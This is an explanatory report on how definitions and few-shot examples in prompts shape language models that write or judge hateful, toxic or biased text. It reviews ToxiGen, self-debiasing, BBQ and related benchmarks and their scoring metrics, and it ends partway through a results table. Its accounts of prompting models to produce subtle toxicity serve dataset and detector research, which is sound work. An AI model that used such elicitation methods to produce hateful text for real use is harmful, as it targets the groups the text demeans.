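# Definitions and few-shot examples in prompts for generating or judging biased content: effects on output and reliability

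## Definitions, examples and the two tasks they steer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers and online platforms use such models to write biased, toxic or hateful text on request and to judge whether existing text is any of these. Both tasks start from a prompt, the text that the user gives the model. The prompt often includes a definition, which states what counts as biased, toxic or hateful, with its rules and exceptions. It often includes a few examples as well, which are sample texts, usually with their correct labels. Papers also call an example a demonstration, an exemplar or a shot. Definitions and examples can both change what the model writes or how it judges a text, and users who rely on the output need to know by how much.

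### What a prompt does to a model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021) give the example that "hat" is more likely than "computer" to follow "the cat in the".

A verdict comes out of the same machinery. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, placed a post in front of the unfinished sentence "This text is" and compared the probabilities of two words that could finish it, such as "respectful" and "toxic". The likelier word was the verdict. In symbols, a model judge (a language model that labels or scores a text) returns the label *y* with the highest value of

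P(*y* | task, definition, examples, text).

Everything to the right of the bar is wording in the prompt. A different definition or example changes the probabilities, sometimes enough to change which label is most likely. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning is further training that does change the weights, and it typically uses thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

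In the vocabulary Brown and colleagues established, zero-shot prompting uses no examples, one-shot uses one, and few-shot uses a small number, which for them meant 10 to 100. Hate speech prompts tend to have fewer. A zero-shot prompt may still contain a definition, though some papers use the term more narrowly. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses "zero-shot" for prompts that give only the name of the task.

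It is doubtful whether a model learns anything from the examples. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls the word "learn" misleading, because the examples may only specify which task the user wants, out of those the model could already do. If so, a definition of hate speech works partly by calling up the idea of hate speech that the model already has from training.

A judging prompt with all its parts might look like this:

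| Part | Placeholder wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the text below is hateful. |
| Definition | A text is hateful if it demeans people because they belong to a social group. Insults that do not refer to a group are not hateful. |
| Examples | [Sentence calling all members of group A stupid]: hateful. [Sentence calling one referee stupid]: not hateful. [Complaint about a late train]: not hateful. |
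| Text | [The post to judge] |
| Answer format | Answer only "hateful" or "not hateful". |

The second example shows the exception in use, which the third does not. The order of the parts of the prompt varies between studies. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in African languages, has one prompt with the text before the definitions and another with the text after them. For German newspaper comments, *Digital Guardians* (2025) combines a short set of hate speech guidelines with a yes-or-no question.

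Chiu and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, one sexist, one racist and one harmless example and had it label further comments. Without a specified answer format, it produced 143 different answers, including "hippie", "grammar" and "what tables?". Adding one line that named the three permitted labels removed nearly all the answers outside those three.

### Writing biased text and judging it

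A user can turn the schematic prompt into a generation prompt by changing the task line to "Write a sentence that is hateful" and deleting the text to judge. The definition then describes the desired output, and the examples give the model a pattern to continue.

The main users of prompts that generate biased content are people building test sets, who need many offensive sentences, including mild-sounding ones that a filter might miss. Social media posts do not always supply the right kind. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and counted ten whose creators had made the texts in-house, by hand or synthetically.

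More kinds of people use models to judge biased content than to generate it. Moderators want to know whether a post breaks their platform's rules. For years many of them used Perspective API, a standalone toxicity scorer, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms moving to language models that read the moderation policy as part of the prompt, so a moderator can edit the definition in an afternoon. Social scientists use model judges to label more posts than they could pay people to read.

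Model evaluators often do both tasks, writing prompts meant to provoke toxic output and then scoring the responses. *TriEval* (2026) modelled its prompts on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle toxicity, and scored the responses with a model judge, partly because an outside service such as Perspective can change between versions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), which studied harmfulness more broadly, used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to write the test prompts and gave its model judge a definition of harmful behaviour with a detailed scoring rubric.

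The two tasks are linked because a person or a model must judge the generated text to determine whether it is hateful. Any doubt about that judgment is also doubt about whether the generation prompt produced hateful text.

### Why a correct label belongs to a definition

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page states that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The UN's working definition covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. Its open-ended list of identity factors includes economic or social origin. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which governs Facebook and Instagram, covers direct attacks on people based on listed characteristics such as race, caste and serious disease. A post that calls people born into poverty "vermin" fits the UN definition, but Meta's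 list of protected characteristics does not include poverty.

Research definitions diverge just as much. *Understanding hate speech* lists gender as an identity factor without specifying which genders. One of the dataset definitions in *To Jev or Not?* (2026) explicitly excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets. A post demeaning men as a group is therefore hateful under the first definition and "nothate" under the second, so whether a model judge is correct to label it hateful depends on which definition the scorer uses.

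Legal definitions reflect local legal traditions and have to leave room for free expression, while a platform needs rules it can enforce. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) points out that academic definitions often depend on the purpose of the research, so two datasets can use the same label for different things.

Toxicity is usually a broader idea than hate speech. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion", whether or not it involves a social group. Telling a stranger that he plays chess like a drunk is toxic under that definition, but few definitions of hate speech would cover it. A text can also be polite and still show social bias. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define social bias as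 unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, that stems from past and present imbalances of power. This includes stereotypes and exclusionary wording as well as outright discrimination. They add that "bias" and "fairness" are normative and subjective terms that often depend on culture, and they criticize much research for assuming some desirable standard without stating it.

*Alignment Inertia* (2026) used as prompts two moderation policies that a single company could reasonably write but that give opposite answers for some posts. Under the permissive policy, a moderator removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanizes people based on a protected characteristic, and leaves up slurs used without that intent. Under the restrictive policy, a moderator removes any post containing a slur, whatever the intent, and any post that is in doubt. The correct label for a post with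 a slur used as a joke between friends is therefore "allow" under the permissive policy and "remove" under the restrictive one.

Most experiments take their correct labels from existing datasets, but datasets don't always report the definitions behind their labels. Of the 135 that Wang and colleagues examined, 41 had their own definition, 71 used an earlier one and 23 reported none, so a score on any of those 23 measures agreement with an unreported definition.

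The label also depends on who applied the definition. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) describes a dataset whose human raters marked the comments they personally found toxic, without a strict definition. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this descriptive annotation. They contrast it with prescriptive annotation, in which raters set their own views aside and apply one written rule. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a moderation engineer needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets fall between the two and serve neither purpose. A prompt that contains a definition looks prescriptive, but experimenters often score the result against partly descriptive labels, so some of the judge's "errors" are only differences between the written rule and the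 raters' personal views.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a human rater and a model judge read the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 50 as hateful, and they both flag 20 of the same posts.

| | Human: hateful | Human: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Model: hateful | 20 | 30 |
| Model: not hateful | 30 | 920 |

If the human's labels count as correct, the judge's accuracy, its share of right answers, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. A judge that never flagged anything would score 95%. Hateful posts are often rare in real data (5.8% in one Twitter dataset that Casanova and colleagues use), so a useless judge can still have high accuracy.

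Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the judge flags. Here both are 20 out of 50, or 40%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which again gives 0.40. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. F1 for "not hateful" is about 0.97, so macro-F1 is about 0.68. The judge that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

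Macro-F1 also reveals the opposite failure. On one dataset, a model that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested had an F1 of 93.5% for hateful posts but only 12.3% for harmless ones, which pulled its macro-F1 down to 52.9%.

All of these measures treat one side's labels as the truth. Cohen's kappa does not. It takes two raters, human or model, and measures how far they agree beyond what luck would produce:

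κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The raters in the table agree on 94% of posts. If each rater flagged 5% of posts at random, both would flag the same post 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% of posts by chance. This gives κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the 94% therefore came from the many posts that neither rater would have flagged anyway.

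Kappa can be much higher even when raw agreement is lower. Two of Schulhoff and colleagues' reviewers sorted 300 articles into relevant and irrelevant and agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.81. Chance agreement works out to only about 58%, because neither label was rare.

Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, to test how written rules affect agreement. Three groups of 20 raters labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Those who went by personal feeling agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. Those with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group, which had only a short definition, agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, no better than the group with no definition. This is a slight concern for prompt writers, whose definitions are often as short as the single sentence *AfriHate* uses to define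 hate.

### The first tests on hate speech

Few-shot prompting became a standard method in 2020, when Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do many language tasks from demonstrations in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. In 2021 Chiu and colleagues tried it on hate speech, using YouTube and Reddit comments already labelled by crowd workers. In their first design, GPT-3 had to say whether a comment was sexist or, separately, racist. Half of the comments were, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. GPT-3 scored 56% zero-shot, 55% with one example and 67% with three. A second design used one sexist, one racist and one harmless example and allowed all three answers. Accuracy rose to 83% for racism and 85% for sexism. However, two thirds of the comments behind each of those figures were harmless, so always answering "neither" would have scored 67%, which makes the improvement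 smaller than it looks. Across ten different sets of three examples, the second design's accuracy on racism ranged from 72% to 91%. Adding a line naming the permitted labels raised the share of comments given exactly the right label from 65% to 71%, but recall for sexist comments fell from 79% to 50%.

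## What definitions and examples do to generated text

In 2021, Chiu and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with examples of racist and sexist comments. That same year, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, gave language models definitions and no examples. They used each definition first to have a model detect toxic text and then to make the model write less of it. Most of the definitions, including the one for toxicity, came almost word for word from Perspective API.

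### One definition for detecting and suppressing

For the detection step, which they call self-diagnosis, Schick and colleagues showed the model a text, asked whether it contained the quality in the definition, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the score is 0.75. The formula excludes the probabilities of all other words the model could have produced.

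One study tested how accurately language models could detect six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity, in sentences generated by OpenAI's GPT-2. It used Perspective's ratings as the correct answers. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and an 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5 averaged 87.3%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because the test set had few borderline cases. For each attribute, it consisted of the 10,000 sentences with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.

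When the question asked only about "toxic language", without defining it, the small models fell to chance while the large ones still did reasonably well, presumably because they had learned a usable concept of toxicity in training. The largest GPT-2 did about equally well with every wording. Both T5 models did best with Perspective's own wording, as expected, since Perspective also supplied the labels. Deleting the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt severely hurt almost every model and did more damage than most of the rewordings.

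Self-debiasing uses the definition while the model is writing. Before each new word, the model computes two sets of probabilities. One follows from the text so far. The other follows from the same text with a sentence in front of it announcing that the text has the unwanted quality. A word that becomes likelier after the announcement is probably a word that contributes to that quality, so the method makes it less likely in the real output. For each word *w*,

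Δ(*w*) = P(*w* | text) − P(*w* | definition, text)

new P(*w*) ∝ α × P(*w* | text), with α = 1 if Δ ≥ 0 and α = e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0.

The decay constant λ sets how harsh the penalty is. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.14 after the announcement. Then Δ is −0.04, and with λ = 50 the factor α is e^(−2), or about 0.135, which reduces the word's probability to 0.0135. The method then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1 again. If it penalized no other word, the total before rescaling was 0.9135, and the word ends up with a probability of about 0.015. With λ = 10, α would be 0.67, and with λ = 100, 0.018.

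The formula uses the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, so it barely affects rare words. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 is ten times as likely, but with λ = 50 its factor is still 0.96.

Schick and colleagues tested the method on 1,225 sentence openings that tend to draw very toxic continuations from models. They had the largest GPT-2 continue each one with all six definitions active at once, and counted a continuation as having an attribute if Perspective gave it a probability of at least 50%. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how well the model still predicts ordinary writing (lower is better).

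| Setting | Continuations with an attribute, average of six | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Definitions, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Definitions, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Definitions, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Keywords only, λ = 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |

The last row, which replaces the definitions with single words and short phrases such as "rude" and "hateful", is the most relevant to prompt writers. Full definitions at λ = 50 suppressed more of the unwanted text than keywords did at λ = 100, and raised perplexity slightly less. So even a 2019 model could make some use of a definition's content beyond its most obvious word. For comparison, banning 403 words lowered the average to 27.2%, about as far as the mildest setting of self-debiasing did.

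Perspective's scores are error-prone, so Schick and colleagues also had crowd workers rate continuations of 100 of the openings. The raters found 39.0% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 19.7% of the debiased ones. Perspective's figures for the same openings were much higher, at 69.0% and 31.0%, but by both measures self-debiasing removed about half of the toxicity. The raters also found the debiased text slightly more fluent, despite its worse perplexity.

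Schick and colleagues give three reasons for asking a model for toxic text in order to avoid it, rather than telling the model what to leave out. First, models of that time handled negation badly. Second, the indirect method makes it easy to suppress several attributes at once. Third, a sentence like "The following text is not racist" would be odd before a remark about the weather, so it makes the model more likely to produce something connected with racism. They base the third reason on how people use language and did not test direct instructions for comparison. Current models follow negative instructions far better, but the third reason doesn't depend on the model being weak.

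A definition can also be too broad. On CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other, an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. Self-debiasing lowered the overall score of RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, from 65.5% to 58.8%, but it worsened the sexual orientation scores of all three tested models. Schick and colleagues point to pairs in which one sentence insults gay people and the other insults straight people in the same words. Both sentences discriminate by sexual orientation, so a description of such discrimination fits both and can't distinguish the stereotyped sentence from the other.

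The method also takes more computation, because each extra definition requires another pass through the model for every word. It evaluates each word using only the text before it, so it can suppress a word that the rest of the sentence would have made harmless. It requires the model's word probabilities, so someone who sees only the finished text cannot use it.

### ToxiGen and prompts made of examples

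In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used examples but no definition. They wanted better training data for toxicity classifiers, which tended to flag harmless sentences that mentioned a minority and miss hateful ones that contained no slurs. Each prompt was a short list of sentences about one group, either all harmless or all subtly toxic, and GPT-3 added another sentence to the list. People chose the harmless examples from news articles and blogs, and the toxic ones from existing collections of online posts.

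The resulting dataset contains 274,186 statements, about half of them generated from toxic prompts. They cover 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. A word-list check found no profanity or slurs in 98.2% of the statements, whereas keyword searches on social media mostly find blatant abuse.

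Hartvigsen and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each of 792 statements. For 90.5% of the statements, most of the raters thought a person had written them. All three raters agreed on whether a statement was toxic, harmless or ambiguous in 55% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, indicating moderate agreement.

The dataset's main weakness is its labels. Each statement has the same label as its prompt, so it counts as toxic if the examples in the prompt were toxic. In a larger check of 8,960 statements, human raters found that GPT-3 had followed harmless examples 90.0% of the time but toxic examples only 57.9% of the time. If the 57.9% rate holds for the whole dataset, raters would reject the toxic label on roughly 55,000 statements. One likely reason for the lower rate is that subtle toxicity depends on what a sentence implies, and a model can copy the topic, length and tone of five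 such sentences without reproducing the implication.

Those percentages are for prompting alone. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 14,174 of the statements with a second method, in which a toxicity classifier influenced GPT-3's choice of words so that the result would be hard to classify. In the larger check, 66.9% of this method's outputs from toxic prompts were toxic, a higher share than for prompting alone. But in a smaller check that gave both methods the same 62 toxic prompts, the share was 40.3% for the second method and 67.7% for prompting alone. I would not rely on either comparison, but in both checks a large minority of the outputs from prompting alone with toxic prompts were not toxic.

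According to the paper's abstract, human raters labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. That percentage is of the statements raters had already judged toxic, not of all statements generated from toxic prompts.

Raters also make mistakes. They marked a cheerful thank-you note to a misogynist online movement as harmless, probably because they didn't recognize the movement's name.

The data was useful for training despite its noisy labels. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT, a small hate speech classifier, on the data and tested it on three datasets of human-written text. They measured how often it scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.50. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 0.47 to 0.66 on the hardest dataset, and from 0.60 on each of the other two to 0.67 and 0.71.

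### Synthetic data after ToxiGen

Later researchers no longer labelled text according to the prompt that generated it. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,838 samples about 34 identity groups from six language models, and three people labelled them. The detectors they tested generally worked on this text but did worse on the output of newer model versions.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 791,283 samples from eight models. Six automated judges, whose prompt contained a one-sentence definition of hate speech, voted on each sample, and a sample counted as hate speech if at least four judges voted that it was. Only 13.9% of the samples met this threshold. Half of the requests had asked for favourable statements about a group, but even if all the hate speech came from the other half, it would make up only about 28% of that half. Labelling samples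 by what was requested, as in ToxiGen, would therefore have mislabelled most of that other half, by the panel's standard. In a check of 400 samples, the majority vote of three human raters matched the panel's label 87.0% of the time.

In self-debiasing, the definition steered the writing itself, while Zhang and colleagues' pipeline uses it afterwards to identify which texts count as hate. The 34 groups include men and straight people, whereas Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately left out groups that have historically held power over others.

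Human raters took 59.0% of the new samples for human writing, compared with 90.5% for ToxiGen. The gap may be due to differences in the texts and rating tasks, and to readers having seen far more machine-written text by 2026 than by 2022, rather than to models becoming worse at imitation.

Another weakness of generated toxic text is its narrow vocabulary. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) gave several models a few examples and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. They used the pairs to train a small model for detoxification, which means rewriting toxic text politely while keeping its meaning. The human-written training data contained 390 different insults, while the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. The synthetic sets also repeated a few words heavily. One model used a single swear word 15,413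 times, compared with 6,080 times for the most common one in the human data.

The detoxifier trained on human data scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Detoxifiers trained on synthetic data scored 0.428 to 0.459 when the neutral sentences came from the same source as the human data, and 0.322 to 0.362 when they came from negative film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the difference to the synthetic data's lack of variety, but their results only partly support this. One of the film-review sets had 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, yet its detoxifier scored 0.338. They also note that adding toxicity to an already negative review often distorted its meaning, which probably explains most of the larger drop with film reviews.

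Examples seem to work better for making toxic text polite than for generating toxic text. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) used few-shot prompting to rewrite existing toxic texts politely and produced 16,000 pairs in German, Spanish, French and Russian. The toxic texts came from real data, so the model only had to remove abuse, not invent its variety.

### Questions that do not ask for bias

Definitions and examples also matter when nobody has asked for a biased text. Bias benchmarks test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. *BBQ* (2021), one of the most widely used, has 58,492 multiple-choice items. In a typical item, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The clear version adds a sentence that identifies who took the notes, and that person is the right answer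 whether or not this fits the stereotype.

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), Si, Gan and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 eight solved BBQ questions before each new one and varied which eight they used. The bias score below is 0 if the model's guesses lean neither toward nor against the stereotype, and 100 if they always follow it.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, clear questions | Bias score, ambiguous questions |
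|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 43.2% | 3.7 |
| Balanced mix | 96.8% | 76.0% | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous, all answered "unknown" | 99.9% | 13.2% | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous, all answered with the stereotype | 2.6% | 97.3% | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous, all answered against the stereotype | 2.5% | 97.0% | 23.6 |
| Stereotyped answers plus a fairness instruction | 96.6% | 51.5% | 1.9 |

Eight examples could thus move the same model from almost always declining to guess to almost never declining. The third row would rank best on bias score alone, although that model got 87% of the clear questions wrong.

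The fifth row does not fit Si and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3 picks up the bias in its examples. Those examples all went against the stereotype, yet the model's guesses leaned towards the stereotype almost as strongly as in the row above. In both sets of examples, the answer always names a person. GPT-3 apparently picked up that "unknown" was never the answer and fell back on the stereotype when it had to name someone.

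GPT-3 did follow the direction of the examples when a test had no "unknown" option. Si and colleagues also used WinoBias, which asks the model whether a pronoun refers to, say, the doctor or the nurse. On the harder sentences, with 16 stereotyped examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was 93.4% accurate when the right answer fit the stereotype and 42.4% accurate when it didn't. With 16 examples against the stereotype, the figures were 50.8% and 80.8%. A balanced set gave 89.2% and 81.1% when the examples were shuffled, but grouping one kind at the end widened the gap.

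The fairness instruction in the last row of the table is the closest thing to a definition in these experiments. It told the model to treat people from different groups equally and to choose "unknown" when information was lacking. The instruction overrode eight contrary examples, but accuracy on clear questions fell from 97.3% to 51.5% because the model often declined to answer even when the answer was given. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found the same trade-off with more recent methods that add debiasing text to the prompt. These methods raised accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions but sharply lowered it on clear ones.

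Even prompt changes that add no content can alter bias scores. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 openly available models 2,016 BBQ questions about gender, each in nine formats. The formats differed in the wording of the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. Without examples in the prompt, each model changed its answer in at least one format for between 52% and 99% of the questions. For one Llama 2 model, the bias score on clear questions varied by 34 points, on a scale from −100 to 100.

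Adding four examples to the prompt cut that 34-point spread to under 8 points and reduced the share of unstable questions to between 10% and 76%. Hida and colleagues took the examples from a different bias category and replaced the people in them with letters to avoid introducing further bias. But for one Falcon model, the spread in the bias score on ambiguous questions grew from 4.6 points to 12.5.

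The format also changed which models looked most biased. Hida and colleagues correlated the 12 models' scores across formats. For accuracy on clear questions, the correlation never fell below 0.82, so the ranking was fairly stable. For bias on ambiguous questions, it fell as low as 0.33 with examples and −0.18 without them. At −0.18, scores in one format don't predict scores in the other. They also tested 12 short warnings against stereotyping. One Llama 2 chat model's average bias score on ambiguous questions was 4.1 without a warning and ranged from 1.0 to 5.3 with one, so some warnings made it more biased.

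Most of these models could hardly do the task. Guessing among three options gives 33% accuracy, and even with examples, seven of the 12 models averaged between 32% and 36% on clear questions. Some of the reshuffling in the rankings is therefore noise from models that were close to guessing. Stronger models are steadier in absolute terms. In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025), GPT-4's average accuracy on BBQ stayed between 94.7% and 96.8% across four English prompts. But on KoBBQ, the Korean counterpart, its average bias score ranged from 0.9 to 2.8 across four Korean prompts, on the same 100-point scale. Although those scores are all low, the highest is about three times the lowest, which would matter when comparing two good models with similar scores.

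### One irrelevant sentence

The formats in those experiments change the question or its layout. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the question the same and adds a sentence before it. The test uses 360 sentence templates with a missing pronoun. In one, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. The model has to choose the pronoun, which refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. In the added sentence, the same mechanic tells the customer that "her" car, or in another version "his" car, will be ready in the morning. The customer's gender is no evidence about the mechanic's, so a model that uses only relevant information should give the same answer as it did without the added sentence.

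None of the five models did, all of them openly available models of moderate size from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Without the added sentence, the choices of four of them correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is, which is the usual sign of a gender stereotype. Once the sentence was added, only Meta's Llama still showed a significant correlation, and only when the customer was male. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. Unrelated sentences without any pronoun had a much weaker effect on the choices overall, so extra text alone does not explain the result.

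Kumar and colleagues used a method called Contextuality-by-Default to test the simplest explanation, that the models repeat whichever pronoun they have just read. The method first accounts for each context's average effect on each answer, which includes plain repetition. It then tests whether the answers still depend on the context in a way that no fixed set of underlying tendencies could produce. The answers did so in 19% of template pairs for Alibaba's Qwen, the lowest rate among the models, and 52% for Microsoft's Phi-4, the highest. In those cases, a tester can't measure the bias once and then correct for context, because there is no single underlying value to correct.

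That figure changes with the order of the options. For OpenAI's model, more than a quarter of the pairs showed this dependence when the masculine option came first, but only 3% did when the feminine option came first. The experiment also didn't compare the models with people, who might be a little quicker to write "she" after reading about a woman's car. A forced choice between two pronouns is a narrow task, though many bias benchmarks use similar items.

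Context could also help identify reliable benchmark items. In *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues (2024) took 2,291 stereotyped statements from CrowS-Pairs and a similar dataset, StereoSet, and had GPT-3.5 write versions with added background. For example, a bare claim that women are bad at some job might become a remark about particular women at a particular office. A statement is a dependable test item if a model assigns it about the same probability with and without the background. A large variation in probability means the original left out something important.

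They measured that variation as a number, cv, and converted it into a score between 0 and 1 that was supposed to be high for dependable items:

COBIAS = ln(1 + cv) / (ln(1 + cv) + 1).

The formula as printed does the reverse. A statement with no variation has cv = 0 and scores 0, the worst possible score. The score is 0.5 at cv = 1.72 and approaches 1 as the variation grows.

This makes the results hard to interpret. Govil and colleagues give the lowest scores to CrowS-Pairs (0.569) and WinoGender (0.578) and the highest to RedditBias (0.762), a set of real Reddit comments, and they read this as a ranking from least to most reliable. They also report a correlation of 0.65 between the score and human ratings of whether 500 of the statements had enough context. If the formula is a misprint, both results may be valid. If they computed the scores with it, the statements that people found most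 complete tended to be the ones whose probability changed most when context was added, which contradicts the theory behind the score. The human ratings are also weak evidence, because the raters were the paper's own authors and their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Testing benchmark items in several contexts is a sound idea, and Kumar and colleagues' results support it, but the published scores are a poor basis for choosing a benchmark.

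### From elicited bias to default behaviour

The more of a text's bias comes from the prompt, the less the text reveals about the model's own tendencies. When GPT-3 was given a list of subtly toxic sentences to continue, it wrote similar sentences that readers would take for human work. This is relevant to misuse, but it doesn't show how often GPT-3 would write such sentences in response to an ordinary request, such as for help with a cover letter.

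Likewise, the 61.1% figure for GPT-2 continuations that Perspective classified as toxic in the self-debiasing experiment does not estimate how toxic GPT-2 is in general, because the sentence openings were chosen because they lead models into toxicity. The figure is useful for comparing GPT-2 with and without the method, since both versions were given the same openings.

There is a reasonable argument for provoking models anyway. Hida and colleagues point out that someone assessing risk needs to know the worst case, which a single mild prompt can hide. An elicited result can also reveal a model's own leaning if the prompt did not supply the direction. For example, the BBQ examples that all went against the stereotype pushed GPT-3 into naming a person, but its lean towards the stereotype can't have come from those examples, so it must have come from training. The WinoBias results are weaker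 evidence of a model's own leaning, because the direction of the errors reversed along with the examples.

A model can lean towards a stereotype when it guesses but still rarely express it. With a balanced set of examples, the same GPT-3 declined to guess on 97% of the ambiguous questions, so the stereotype could seldom appear. How often it appears in practice depends on how often users' requests force the model to guess, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

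Refusals also affect how models compare. Zhang and colleagues sent the same 155,380 requests to each of their eight models and report the share of usable answers that was hate speech. Claude 3 Haiku looks slightly worse than GPT-4o mini on this measure, at 4.3% versus 3.6%, but it gave a usable answer to only 12.3% of the requests, compared with 70.5% for GPT-4o mini. As a share of all requests, the rates are about 0.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and 2.5% for GPT-4o mini, which reverses the order. Neither rate measures how often a model produces hate speech by default. That would require a sample of ordinary requests, with no definition of hate or biased examples in the prompt, and most of those requests would have nothing to do with any of the 34 groups.

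## How the scope and wording of a definition change verdicts

Definitions of hate speech can differ in scope (which texts they cover) and in wording, and either difference can change a model judge's verdict. Most experiments can't separate the two effects because they compare definitions from different sources, which differ in both.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tried to vary only the scope of a definition. They collected 20 definitions: 13 from the research literature, three from social media platforms, two from official documents and two written by ChatGPT and Gemini. They split these into 14 elements and recombined them into new definitions, keeping the wording of each element the same.

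### Definitions built from parts

The elements form three layers. The first contains the four that a definition almost always needs: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and characteristics attributed to the target's group. Without that link, the definition would cover any offensive language aimed at people.

The second layer spells out the first, for example by listing kinds of hostility (threats, calls for exclusion) or characteristics (race, religion, disability). The third adds new information: consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, sample sentences and references to laws. Melis and colleagues left the last two out of their prompts and merged the two kinds of consequences.

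They tested the definitions in two steps on three fairly small models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL. In the first step, they took a base definition with the four core elements, extended one or more of them, and chose the version with the highest macro-F1 for each model and dataset. In the second step, they added a list of characteristics to that version, either alone or together with consequences, an exception or a clause on implicit hate. For comparison, they ran a prompt with no definition and one with the definition used by the dataset's creators.

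The three datasets were HateCheck (short synthetic sentences that test particular weaknesses of hate speech detectors), Learning from the Worst (deliberately difficult texts), and Measuring Hate Speech (real social media posts). Each test set had 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful, so a judge that labeled every text hateful would have a macro-F1 of about 40.5%.

| Dataset and model | No definition | Dataset's own | Base definition | Best built definition |
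|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, Llama-3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck, Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck, Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst, Llama-3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Learning from the Worst, Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst, Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
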